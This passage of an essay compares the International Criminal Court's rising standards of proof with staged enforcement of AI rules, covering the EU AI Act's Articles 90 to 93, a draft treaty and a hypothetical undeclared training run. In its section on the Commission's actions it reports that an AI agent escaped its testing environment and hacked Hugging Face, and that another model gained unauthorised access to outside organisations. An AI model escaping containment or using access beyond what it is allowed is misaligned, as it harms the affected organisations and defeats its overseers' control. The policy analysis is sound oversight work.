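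The evidence linked Abd-Al-Rahman directly to the crimes, which the Prosecutor's evidence against Ngudjolo and Gbagbo had not done. Witnesses put him at the scene, and the judges found that he had given orders, beaten prisoners himself and been present when his men took detainees away to kill them. He denied being the commander known as Ali Kushayb, so the judges had to be sure of his identity, but they did not have to infer from distant events what he knew or whether he was in charge. The Sudanese news outlet Dabanga explains that they entered no conviction on four further counts only because other counts already covered the same conduct.

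Yekatom, too, had led fighters on the ground. Ngaïssona was further from the violence, and the judges convicted him of assisting the militia's crimes. This required proof that he had knowingly helped, but not that he had commanded the attackers. The Prosecutor had failed to prove such command against Ngudjolo. The choice of charge can therefore matter as much as the amount of evidence.

Neither man was convicted on every charge. According to the Coalition for the ICC, the judges did not uphold charges against Ngaïssona for pillaging, rape and attacks on religious buildings in the town of Bossangoa. A majority also rejected the charge that Yekatom had recruited and used children under fifteen. The International Federation for Human Rights regretted the lack of convictions for rape and the use of child soldiers because these crimes were well documented. But proof that a crime was widespread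 in a war doesn't show that a particular defendant is responsible for it.

The 2025 verdicts may still change on appeal. Abd-Al-Rahman filed notice of appeal in November 2025, and his appeal was still pending in January 2026. The Appeals Chamber does not appear to have ruled on either judgment since.

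## What happened to cases as the threshold rose

The case against Rodrigo Duterte has cleared three of the Court's four thresholds, and he now faces the fourth at a trial that opened on 30 November 2026. Judges published their reasons at each earlier stage, so readers can compare the Prosecutor's allegations and the evidence across those stages.

### The Philippines, stage by stage

Judges could authorise the investigation into the Philippine "war on drugs" without a named suspect. The ICC's *Decision on the Prosecutor's request for authorisation of an investigation* (2021) relied on 391 items, including police reports, United Nations documents, press articles and studies by non-governmental organisations. Victims also sent 204 submissions on behalf of 1,530 individuals and 1,050 families. The Prosecutor estimated that between 12,000 and 30,000 civilians had died in the campaign from July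 2016 to March 2019. The Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency acknowledged 5,281 deaths in anti-drug operations.

The dispute was over how these people had died. The police regularly said that suspects had fired first. They said this about Kian Delos Santos, who was 17, but witnesses and security footage indicated that officers had dragged him unarmed into an alley. An autopsy showed that two of the three bullets hit him while he lay face down. The United Nations human rights office found that police had repeatedly recovered guns with the same serial numbers from different victims in different places. Like the majority in the Comoros case, the judges treated the conflicting accounts as a reason to investigate, without deciding whether the police had acted in self-defence.

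By March 2025 the number of killings in the case had fallen from thousands to 43. In the ICC's *Warrant of Arrest for Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2025), the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that a group called the Davao Death Squad had killed 19 people in and around Davao City, where Duterte was mayor, and that police or people under their supervision had killed 24 others elsewhere. The number fell mainly because a warrant requires evidence about particular crimes and a particular suspect. It still appeared to the judges that thousands of people had died, and they treated the 43 as a sample.

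The judges also rejected part of the application, although no defence lawyer had argued against it. The Prosecutor had alleged torture and rape as well as murder, but the judges saw too little evidence connecting the torture and rape to the wider attack on alleged criminals. They left out one killing because the victim seemed to have been killed for an unrelated reason.

When ICC judges confirmed the charges a year later, in April 2026, they considered a longer list of 49 incidents with 78 victims, two of whom had survived. The number of victims in Davao was still 19, so all the added victims were from Duterte's presidency. To show that the killings took place, the Prosecutor relied on 26 witnesses, 11 of them insiders, along with police files, ballistic and autopsy reports, photographs and surveillance video.

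The insiders mattered most because they could contradict the claim of self-defence. Several described how the killers had planted drugs and guns on the bodies, and sometimes fired a gun in the dead person's hand. In 2021 the judges had known of such accounts mainly through journalists and non-governmental organisations, but now the Prosecutor had statements from the insiders.

By the time Duterte's trial opened, the charges listed 84 murders and two attempted murders, and the Prosecutor planned to call 70 to 100 witnesses, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). Interaksyon's *Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians', prosecutors say at ICC trial opening* (2026) reports that lawyers represent more than 500 alleged victims. Duterte pleaded not guilty.

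| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage | Killings alleged or accepted | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation authorised | 15 September 2021 | – | 12,000 to 30,000 (Prosecutor's estimate) | Official documents, press and NGO reports, victims' submissions |
| Arrest warrant | 7 March 2025 | Almost 3 years 6 months | 43, in 29 incidents | The Prosecutor's material on each incident |
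| Charges confirmed | 23 April 2026 | 13 and a half months | 76, plus 2 attempted | Statements from insiders and other witnesses, police files, video, speeches |
| Trial opened | 30 November 2026 | 7 months | 84, plus 2 attempted | 70 to 100 witnesses planned |

Of the 2,016 days between the request to investigate and the opening of the trial, the judges spent only 194 deciding whether the evidence was good enough. They took 114 days over the request, 25 over the warrant and 55 after the confirmation hearing.

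Much of the delay came from objections. The Philippine government asked the Prosecutor in November 2021 to defer to its own investigations, and the judges did not let the Prosecutor resume until January 2023. After Duterte's arrest, judges delayed the confirmation hearing by five months while they considered a claim that he was too ill to take part. They rejected it, and ICC (2026) records that a panel of experts later also found him fit to stand trial. An AI agency that needed to act within weeks would therefore gain little from faster judges alone. It would also need time limits on objections and the power to order a pause while it considered them.

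### Counting the outcomes

Published totals for the Court differ, partly because people count different things. The ICC's *The Court Today* (2024) listed 49 arrest warrants, 9 summonses and 32 cases in June 2024. All nine people who received a summons appeared voluntarily, but states had carried out only 21 of the warrants. The *International Criminal Court (ICC) case tracker* (2024), a public spreadsheet, listed 64 known defendants in October 2024, counting Jean-Pierre Bemba twice because he had two cases. It listed 26 as at large, though some may have been dead or in national custody. In *Welcome to the ICC “Facts and figures”* (2019), JusticeInfo.net checked the numbers on the Court's own website and found many of them wrong or misleading.

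For example, the spreadsheet gave a total of eleven convictions, as did JusticeInfo.net's *The International Criminal Court* in early 2025. But five were for interfering with witnesses in Bemba's trial, and one of those was of Bemba himself, whom the appeal judges acquitted of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The table below covers everyone whose charges for the Court's main crimes had reached a final confirmation decision by 31 December 2025. It leaves out offences against the administration of justice and counts each person once, by their latest outcome as of that date. A person counts as confirmed if judges sent at least one charge to trial.

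| Outcome | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Judges declined to confirm any charge | 4 | Abu Garda, Mbarushimana, Kosgey, Ali |
| Convicted | 9 | Lubanga, Katanga, Al Mahdi, Ntaganda, Ongwen, Al Hassan, Yekatom, Ngaïssona, Abd-Al-Rahman |
| Acquitted at trial or on appeal | 4 | Ngudjolo, Bemba, Gbagbo, Blé Goudé |
| Judges ended the trial without a verdict | 2 | Ruto, Sang |
| Prosecutor withdrew confirmed charges | 2 | Kenyatta, Muthaura |
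| Died before trial | 1 | Jerbo |
| Unfinished | 3 | Banda, Said, Kony |

Judges therefore confirmed charges against 21 of these 25 people. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *International Justice Update* (2026) reports that in 2026 they also confirmed charges against Duterte and Khaled El Hishri, a former official at a Libyan prison. It also reports that in July 2026 judges let the Prosecutor withdraw the charges against Abdallah Banda, a Sudanese rebel commander who had been awaiting trial since 2011, mostly as a fugitive.

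Far more suspects have avoided trial by staying out of the Court's reach than by defeating the charges at the confirmation hearing. In January 2025, for example, Italian police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, who had allegedly run prisons in Tripoli. No judge had found fault with the evidence, but according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Key ICC Developments H1 2025* (2025), Italy then reportedly released him and flew him back to Libya without consulting the Court.

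### Does the filter work?

Defenders of the Court can read these numbers as a sign that the stages work. A threshold below proof beyond reasonable doubt is supposed to let through some cases that later fail. If every confirmed case had ended in a conviction, the confirmation hearing would have become the real trial, and some guilty people would probably have gone free because the Prosecutor's evidence was not ready in time. The hearing also stopped four cases before the suspects had to stand trial. The acquittals show that trial judges do not feel bound by pre-trial judges' decisions.

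Critics say that weak cases pass the early stages and fail late. Of the 21 people with confirmed charges, 17 had a result by the end of 2025; one of the others had died and three had unfinished cases. Nine of the 17 stood convicted. The other eight cases used the Court's resources and kept some of the accused in custody for years. Bemba spent ten years in custody before his acquittal on appeal, and Ngudjolo nearly five before his acquittal at trial. The confirmation hearing looks too easy to pass when it stops only four people out of 25 and almost half of the completed cases it lets through end without a conviction.

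The failure rate alone can't settle this. There were only 17 cases, and even if they were independent, nine convictions would be compatible with a long-run conviction rate anywhere from about 31 to 74 per cent. They were not independent, because four of the eight failures came from Kenya, where the same political struggle affected all four. Excluding Kenya, the Court convicted in nine of 13 cases, or 69 per cent.

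The weaknesses in these cases became visible at different stages. Gbagbo's case supports the critics, because pre-trial judges had already doubted the evidence that later failed at trial. In Ngudjolo's case, the trial judges disbelieved important witnesses after hearing them in person, which would have been harder for pre-trial judges working from written statements. Appeal judges overturned Bemba's conviction largely because they disagreed with the trial judges about what a distant commander could reasonably do. A stricter confirmation hearing might have stopped Gbagbo's case but probably not Bemba's.

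The outcome of the hearing also depends on how strongly the defence contests the case. Three Sudanese rebel leaders faced charges over the same attack on African Union peacekeepers in Darfur in September 2007. The first, Bahar Abu Garda, contested the evidence, and the ICC lists his charges as not confirmed. The other two, Banda and Saleh Jerbo, chose not to dispute the main facts at that stage, and judges confirmed the charges against both in 2011. Jerbo died in 2013, and the case against Banda ended with the withdrawal in 2026. The evidence about each man's role differed, which limits the comparison, but it suggests that a threshold screens out fewer weak cases when the defence doesn't challenge the evidence.

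### Kenya and evidence that got worse

In Kenya, part of the evidence disappeared between one stage and the next, but both readings depend on a case's strength staying the same while the Court gradually discovers it.

Judges confirmed charges against four of the six Kenyan suspects in January 2012. They rejected the case against Henry Kosgey, a politician, because it depended on one anonymous witness whose account lacked enough corroboration. Within fourteen months, Fatou Bensouda, then the Prosecutor, had to withdraw the charges against Francis Muthaura, the former head of the civil service. The main witness against him had taken back a crucial part of his account and admitted accepting bribes. Bensouda said other potential witnesses had died or were too afraid to testify.

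The case against Uhuru Kenyatta failed more slowly. He became president of Kenya in April 2013, so the Prosecutor needed help from a government he now led. That December, she told the judges that one important witness no longer wanted to testify and that another had admitted lying about a crucial event. She asked for more time, partly to obtain telephone and financial records from the Kenyan authorities. A year later the judges refused to wait any longer, and she withdrew the charges.

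William Ruto and Joshua Sang went on trial, but by Bensouda's count 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify against them withdrew. The trial judges let her use earlier statements by five people, most of whom had since changed their stories. In February 2016 the appeal judges excluded those statements because the rule that allowed them had come into force after the trial began, and applying it would have harmed the accused. Two months later the trial judges ended the case.

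The Prosecutor also charged Paul Gicheru, a Kenyan lawyer, with corruptly influencing witnesses in the Ruto case. According to the ICC, judges confirmed the charges in July 2021 and his trial opened in February 2022. He pleaded not guilty and died that September, before the judges reached a verdict.

Witness interference does not fully explain what happened in the Kenyan cases. In April 2013 Christine Van den Wyngaert, then one of Kenyatta's trial judges, questioned whether the Prosecutor had investigated properly before the confirmation hearing, because so much of the evidence was collected afterwards. A witness who changes their story may have been lying the first time. Once money or threats are involved, judges have trouble trusting either version, so they can't easily tell whether the case was strong before the interference or weak from the start. The Kenyan cases therefore prove neither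 that the pre-trial judges made a mistake in 2012 nor that the accused were guilty.

These cases do show that a higher threshold can be harder to meet simply because it comes later. While investigators look for more evidence, suspects have time to reach the witnesses. Article 56 of the Statute partly addresses this by letting judges arrange to take testimony early, with a defence lawyer present, if it may not be available at trial. The Court did this in 2015 with women who said that the Ugandan rebel commander Dominic Ongwen had abused them, and it convicted him in 2021.

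An AI agency would need something similar from its first inquiry. Employees who report a secret training run might later lose their nerve or take money to keep quiet, and the developer could delete its records. Inspectors could record testimony at once, let the developer's lawyers question the witnesses, and store copies of computer logs where the developer could not alter them. Otherwise, evidence that was good enough for an inspection might be too weak months later to justify a lasting halt, even though the danger had not changed.

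### Can decision-makers tell the thresholds apart?

A series of rising thresholds works only if the people who apply them demand more evidence each time. The three Philippine decisions cannot prove that judges do this, because the Prosecutor won each time with better evidence than before. Two judges, Reine Alapini-Gansou and María del Socorro Flores Liera, took part in all three. The judges may have demanded more at each stage, or they may have demanded the same amount throughout and received more than they needed.

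Research on other courts gives some reason for doubt. For *Fact-Finding Without Facts* (2010), the law professor Nancy Combs read thousands of pages of transcripts from the international tribunals for Rwanda, Sierra Leone and East Timor. Many witnesses could not give dates, distances or the order of events, often because of poor translation, limited schooling or cultural differences. In the Rwandan trials she examined, the testimony of more than half of the prosecution witnesses seriously contradicted their own earlier statements. Judges usually explained these contradictions away and convicted most defendants. Combs concluded that the tribunals found facts more loosely than they admitted, partly by drawing inferences from the positions the defendants had held.

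If she is right, a court can say "beyond reasonable doubt" while applying a lower standard. Her evidence is limited, because an investigator may have recorded the earlier statement wrongly, and nobody knows how many of the convicted were innocent. The ICC judges who acquitted Ngudjolo and Gbagbo were much less forgiving of poor evidence. That is reassuring for defendants, but it also means that international judges have demanded different amounts of proof under the same stated standard.

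A more direct method is to ask judges for a number. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues on a federal court in New York what probability of guilt each standard required. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, their answers ranged from 76 to 95 per cent. The law professor C. M. A. McCauliff later surveyed federal judges across the United States and published about 170 replies in 1982. On average, the judges put reasonable suspicion, which allows the police to stop someone briefly, at roughly 30 per cent. They put probable cause, which is needed for an arrest, at about 45 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 per cent.

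As a group, the judges ranked the standards in the right order, with clear gaps between them. But individual answers varied so much that some judges required less for an arrest than others did for a brief stop. A suspect's chances could depend more on which judge was sitting than on which of the two lower standards applied. The ICC's two lowest thresholds are worded even more alike, so they could easily have the same problem.

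In experiments published in 1985, the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors a civil dispute and one of three standards of proof. Some jurors read the usual legal definition of their standard. Others read a definition that required them to be 51, 71 or 91 per cent sure. The jurors given percentages found for the claimant less often as the standard rose, as intended. A stricter standard made no reliable difference to the verdicts of those who read only the legal definitions.

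These people were not trained judges, and they did not have to defend their verdicts in a long written judgment that other judges could overturn. International judges probably do better. But the result is another reason for an AI agreement not to rely on wording alone. Each panel member could record, with reasons, how likely they thought it was that a developer had broken the rules, and how likely it would have to be to justify the measure. The numbers would be rough, but if two members disagreed about a pause, others could tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or about the threshold.

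## The case for tying AI responses to rising proof

An agency enforcing an AI agreement would often start with little evidence, such as a rumour, an odd electricity bill or a complaint from one employee. If all it could do was shut a project down, it would have to choose between ignoring the evidence and stopping work that might be harmless. If it could also take smaller steps, it could ask questions when the evidence was slight and keep harsher measures for when the evidence was strong.

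### Why start with small steps?

The four responses place very different burdens on a company. Answering a letter takes its lawyers a few days. An inspection takes more staff time and may expose trade secrets. A pause leaves thousands of expensive chips idle while competitors carry on, and a halt could ruin the company. A single standard of proof for all four would be wrong for most of them. If it were low enough for a letter, gossip from a rival could be enough to close a company. Raising it to the level appropriate for a halt would prevent the agency from sending a letter until it already had most of the information it wanted to ask for.

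Small steps also produce the evidence for larger ones. This is the main defence of the Court's low threshold for opening an investigation, and it is stronger for AI. A secret training run may leave little evidence outside the data centre except its electricity use, whereas a massacre leaves graves and survivors. The developer holds the computer logs, the test results and the model itself, so an agency that cannot demand them may never have a strong case.

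The first evidence of a violation will probably come from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check what others are doing with large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on technology built into the chips or attached to them, and much of it doesn't exist yet or lacks serious testing. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies, which could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. But how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An agency might therefore wait a long time if it ignored a report until a second source confirmed it.

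Rising thresholds would also make it easier for governments to let inspectors in. The United States and China would each worry that the other might use inspections to spy on its companies or slow them down. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Requiring a threshold of proof before inspectors can enter a building gives some protection against these risks. Because the threshold for a halt is much higher, a government that accepts an inspection is still far from accepting a shutdown. A developer with nothing to hide also has a reason to answer early questions fully, because good answers end the inquiry with little disruption.

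The Court's record gives this argument some support, since the Philippine investigation produced the insiders' statements that the later stages relied on. But the Kenyan cases are a warning that small steps help only if the agency also secures the evidence it already has.

Some campaigners already want regulators to work upwards through a series of measures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society organisations, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The letter urges European leaders to follow requests for information with "the full escalation ladder", from testing models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. Requiring a higher standard of proof for each successive measure, as the Court does, would go further. The case for doing so is an inference from the Court's practice and two sets of AI rules,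 the European Union's AI Act and a draft treaty published in 2025.

### Articles 90 to 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing in force to a staged scheme. It sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, and stricter rules for the most advanced models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Articles 90 to 93 provide for an alert and three kinds of power.

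A scientific panel of independent experts sends the alert. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may do so if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the legal conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. After informing a board of member-state representatives, the Commission can then use its other powers to look into the matter.

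A separate regulation requires the AI Office to process an alert within two weeks and either take a measure or close the alert, according to Springlex's copy of the text, *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

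The regulation also says that at least a simple majority of the panel should support an alert. This voting rule does not settle how convincing the evidence must be. For example, thirty experts who each thought a danger barely possible could outvote twenty who thought there was none.

The AI Office can also start without an alert. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* allows it to request the documents that companies must keep about their models, and any other information it needs to assess whether they are following the rules. It doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing first. This power resembles the ICC Prosecutor's preliminary examination, except that a company must answer the Commission. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

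The next power is to test the model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office or independent experts can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. They may do this for either of two reasons:

- The information from the company is not enough to tell whether it has followed the rules.
- The Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel.

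Neither reason requires strong evidence that anything is wrong. The first applies when information is missing, so a company that gives vague answers makes an evaluation more likely. Necessity alone would never justify an arrest at the Court, but testing a model does far less harm than jailing a person.

The final power covers several measures, which do not all require the same level of proof. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This follows the logic of rising proof, since the earlier step has to produce the evidence for this one. But the same article also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, without repeating the requirement of serious concern or a prior evaluation. The only condition is the general one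 that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires stronger evidence to request a new safeguard than to request that the whole model be taken off the market.

A court would probably not read it so literally. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall based on slight evidence would hardly meet that test. The difference may also be justified, because a model that is already causing harm might have to come off the market before anyone could finish an evaluation. But the Act could have covered such cases with an emergency power that had a short time limit. A company facing a recall cannot tell from the article how strong the evidence has to be.

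Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Extreme cases" reasonably describes when to recall a model, but the phrase does not appear in Article 93.

The Act also lets the Commission end a case early. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there is no reason to act further. This can deal with a danger without anyone having to prove it. But a company might offer modest changes to stop the Commission from looking more closely, so an agency should be sure it understands the problem before it accepts an offer.

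Even a recall would not halt training. Article 93 deals with whether a model is available on the EU market, so a company that withdrew its model could still train a larger one.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission could start using these powers on 2 August 2026. In explaining the change, it said informal talks with companies were its first choice and that the AI Office might use its formal powers where talks were not enough. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

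Two incidents that summer provided the first serious test. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, says the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

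The scientific panel helped write the AI Office's questions to the companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. This account of the 23 November meeting doesn't mention any formal alert from the panel.

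By 6 December the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

This may encourage supporters of rising proof. The Commission used its least demanding formal power within about three weeks of getting it, and moved from voluntary documents to compulsory questions when the documents fell short. It did not need to prove that either company had broken the law before asking.

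The later steps have been slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and about five months later the Commission was still asking questions. The two-week limit applies only to alerts, and the Act sets no deadline for moving from a request to an evaluation or for dropping the matter.

Better evidence might not speed things up much, since both companies have admitted that the incidents happened. The main dispute is whether the Act covers them. The Act exempts research, and Stanciuc notes that some legal experts doubt it covers incidents during testing. People close to the Commission's work think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. As in the Kenya decision, the disagreement is about what has to be proved, not how convincingly. An AI agreement would avoid this problem if it explicitly applied its rules to models in training and testing as well as to those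 on sale.

### The steps in a draft treaty

The AI Act applies to a market whose members already share courts and an executive, but a worldwide agreement would have to work between rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete draft of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their agreement would stop its development, mostly by limiting training and research, until people knew how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council.

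Articles X and XI of the draft deal with suspected violations. The process begins with "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The Council can then request more information or call for a challenge inspection, an inspection of a suspected site at another state's request. If it finds a violation, it can move on to a list of remedies. The agreement as a whole provides for pressure that includes sanctions and visa bans.

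Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to combine whistleblowers and intelligence work with records of chip sales and monitoring of electricity use. Each source makes up for a weakness in another. An employee can explain what a building is for but may be lying. Electricity readings don't depend on the employee's honesty, though they can't show what the chips were doing.

"Credible" is a sensible standard for the start of this process, but it mostly describes whether a report deserves belief, and an honest witness may have seen something with an innocent explanation. A credible report is enough for a request for information and perhaps for an inspection. A finding of violation that could lead to sanctions should require more proof, and an agreement should state how much more. Otherwise, its members will first argue about it during a crisis.

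The draft's rule about the size of training runs makes proof easier. Inspectors only have to show what a developer did, which they can work out from chips, electricity and logs. Without such a rule, they would have to prove from the start that the resulting model would be dangerous.

### An illustrative scheme

If an agreement required developers to declare every training run above a certain size and allowed an agency to halt dangerous ones, the Court's thresholds could apply as follows. The time limits are only examples.

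| Response | What the agency must show | Who decides | Developer's right of reply | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Reason to suspect that someone has broken a rule | The chief inspector | Written answers within 5 days | 30 days |
| Inspection | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach took place at a particular site | A duty panel of three | None beforehand; staff can accompany the inspectors and comment on their report | 14 days |
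| Temporary pause | Substantial grounds to believe that there was a breach, and a possibility that it will continue | The duty panel | A hearing first, or within 5 days if a warning would be risky | 60 days, with one extension of up to 60 days |
| Lasting halt | A breach beyond reasonable doubt, and substantial grounds to believe that further training would create a serious risk | A new panel of five | A full hearing with questioning of witnesses, and an appeal | No fixed end, but it lapses unless the agency proves the risk again every year |

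The burden of proof stays with the agency throughout. Each decision in the table requires a trigger finding, meaning an official finding that the conditions for that response have been met. The decision-maker would have to publish reasons for the finding as soon as secrecy allowed.

To justify a halt, the agency has to prove two things, each to a different standard. Inspectors with access to the machines can often establish almost completely whether a breach happened. But nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt what the model would do after more training, because that is a prediction. The *Soering* test, strong evidence of a real risk, suits that prediction better. The agency should also have to meet this test before extending a pause.

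The expiry dates are meant to stop the agency from leaving a case open for years, as happened with the ICC's preliminary examination of Afghanistan. A chief inspector who has learned nothing useful after 30 days must close the inquiry, although a new report could start another. The developer's objections also have time limits, and a pause stays in force while the panel considers an objection.

The scheme also needs to avoid the problem in the Comoros case, where judges could not make the Prosecutor investigate. If the chief inspector refuses to open an inquiry or ask for an inspection, any member state should be able to take the matter to the duty panel, which could order either step.

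The last two steps require a breach, so the agency still could not stop a developer that had followed every rule. Better rules could narrow this gap, for instance by forbidding developers to continue training a model that fails certain safety tests. But they could not close it, because the people writing them would have to foresee every danger.

### An undeclared training run

A hypothetical case shows how the steps would work together. An engineer tells the agency that her employer has been training a large model since March without declaring it. She names the building and the date the run began. The company has told the authorities that it uses that building only to run existing models for customers. The engineer might be right, but she might also have misunderstood a project she saw only part of, or be acting out of anger over a missed promotion.

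#### The inquiry

Her report is specific enough for the agency to check, so on day 2 the chief inspector opens an inquiry. The agency records her testimony at once, and an independent lawyer questions her about it, in case she later withdraws or somebody pressures her. The agency then writes to the company, asking for its records on the whole building and forbidding it to delete anything. The agency doesn't mention the run she described, to avoid revealing that an employee has talked.

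The company replies on day 7 that it has only been serving customers. But the electricity supplier's records show that the building has used almost the same amount of power day and night for weeks, and customers' use would normally fall at night. The company could have been filling quiet hours with other work, but a secret training run is also a reasonable explanation. As in the al-Bashir ruling, that is enough for reasonable grounds, and the evidence points to a particular building. The duty panel orders an inspection on day 9.

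#### The inspection and the pause

The inspectors arrive the next morning without warning. They find that the machines have been saving copies of a large model every few hours since March. The training run is still going, and its total computation is already several times the threshold for declaring a run. The chief engineer says the company is repairing an older model that it declared two years ago.

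The inspectors now have concrete evidence and can explain step by step how it shows a breach. On day 13 the panel orders a pause without warning the company, which could otherwise copy the model to another site. The panel hears the company's lawyers on day 17. They repeat that this was a repair, but they can't explain why it needed so much computation, and the panel keeps the pause in place.

During the pause, inspectors examine the first saved copy. A repair would have started from the older model's internal numbers, but this copy's numbers are random, as they are when a developer starts a new model. Three employees confirm in separate interviews that the company was building a new system. An undeclared run is now the only reasonable explanation.

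The table below shows how the evidence might change the panel's estimate, assuming the panel put the chance of a breach at one in four after the engineer's report. The third column shows how many times more likely each finding would be if there had been a breach than if there had not. Each finding multiplies the odds by that number, as in the example of the colonel.

| Evidence | Which step made it available | How much more likely if there was a breach | Chance of a breach |
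|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's report | None | – | 25% |
| Steady electricity use | Inquiry | 4 times | 57% |
| Saved copies and total computation | Inspection | 10 times | 93% |
| Random numbers in the first copy | Pause | 20 times | 99.6% |

The figures are made up, and they assume that the findings are independent. That is plausible here because neither the electricity supplier's information nor the machines' came from the engineer. The agency could not have obtained the last two findings when she first contacted it. If it had needed a 90 per cent chance of a breach before acting, it would have set her report aside.

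#### The halt, and other possible endings

To get a lasting halt, the agency must prove the breach and also present strong evidence that further training would create a serious risk. If testers found that even the unfinished model could break into well-defended company networks without human help, and that its abilities had been growing quickly from one saved copy to the next, a new panel could reasonably order a halt. If the tests showed that the model was no more dangerous than those already on sale, the pause would end. The company would then have to declare the run and accept whatever penalty the agreement set for hiding it, but it could carry on training.

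The case could also have ended much earlier. If the building's electricity use had fallen every night, as expected of a business serving customers, the engineer's report would have looked weaker. The chief inspector might have asked her a few more questions and closed the inquiry without anyone entering the building. The company would have spent a few days on paperwork because of the false alarm.

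The case is harder if the company refuses to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and also as a violation in itself. The Court may not draw conclusions from a suspect's silence, but a company that refuses an inspection does not face prison as a suspect does. A refusal should count heavily towards a pause. It should not be enough on its own for a lasting halt, because a company with no secret training run might still want to keep a rival government's inspectors away from its designs.

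Although the agency in this example moved quickly, the company kept training its model for twelve days between the engineer's report and the pause. That delay did little harm if the run had months to go. If the run had been due to finish in a week, the inspectors would have found a completed model, and perhaps several copies of it elsewhere.

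## Three alternatives: strong proof first, safety shown first, or fixed limits

In the example of the undeclared training run, the agency carried the burden of proof throughout and needed stronger evidence for each harsher step. Many people who want rules for AI favour other approaches. Some would allow no burdensome restriction until the evidence could persuade a sceptic. Some would make developers show that a model is safe before they build it. Others would ban training above a fixed size so that nobody has to argue about danger case by case.

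### Strong proof first

Besides the developer, a halt hurts the patients, students and businesses who lose whatever the model would have done for them. Many of them may not believe the model was dangerous. Supporters of strong proof think a government owes these people a justification they could accept. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat this as a principle of liberal democracy, under which the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

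Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a similar position in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), the researcher Luca Righetti tried to work out what evidence would be good enough in the case of biological weapons. By then the UK's AI Safety Institute had found that leading models answered difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look things up online. But making a virus takes more than factual knowledge. On a harder test by the start-up Future House, which involved working out why a laboratory procedure had failed,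 models did much worse than PhD researchers. Even a model that passed this test might be little help to a beginner who didn't know what to ask or how to use a pipette.

Righetti objects that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Companies respond by making the tests gradually harder, so a dangerous model could arrive before anyone has a test that would persuade decision-makers to act. He would first ask what result would justify very costly measures, then design a test that could produce it.

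His example is a randomised trial in which people without training try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each participant gets $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory with the kind of equipment a garage lab would have. Half have an AI mentor and the other half have only the internet. Participants must themselves find the right procedure, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks on customers.

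The comparison between the groups matters as much as the success rate. One reader of the post pointed out that if both groups often succeeded, the danger would be real but safeguards on AI would do little to reduce it. Researchers reported a similar trial in 2026. But even a perfect trial needs a threshold, and Righetti leaves open whether a success rate of 5 per cent would be alarming enough or whether it would have to be 50. He wants people to agree on the tests in advance, which would also make it harder for either side to change its demands after seeing the result.

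#### Can a high standard hide the evidence?

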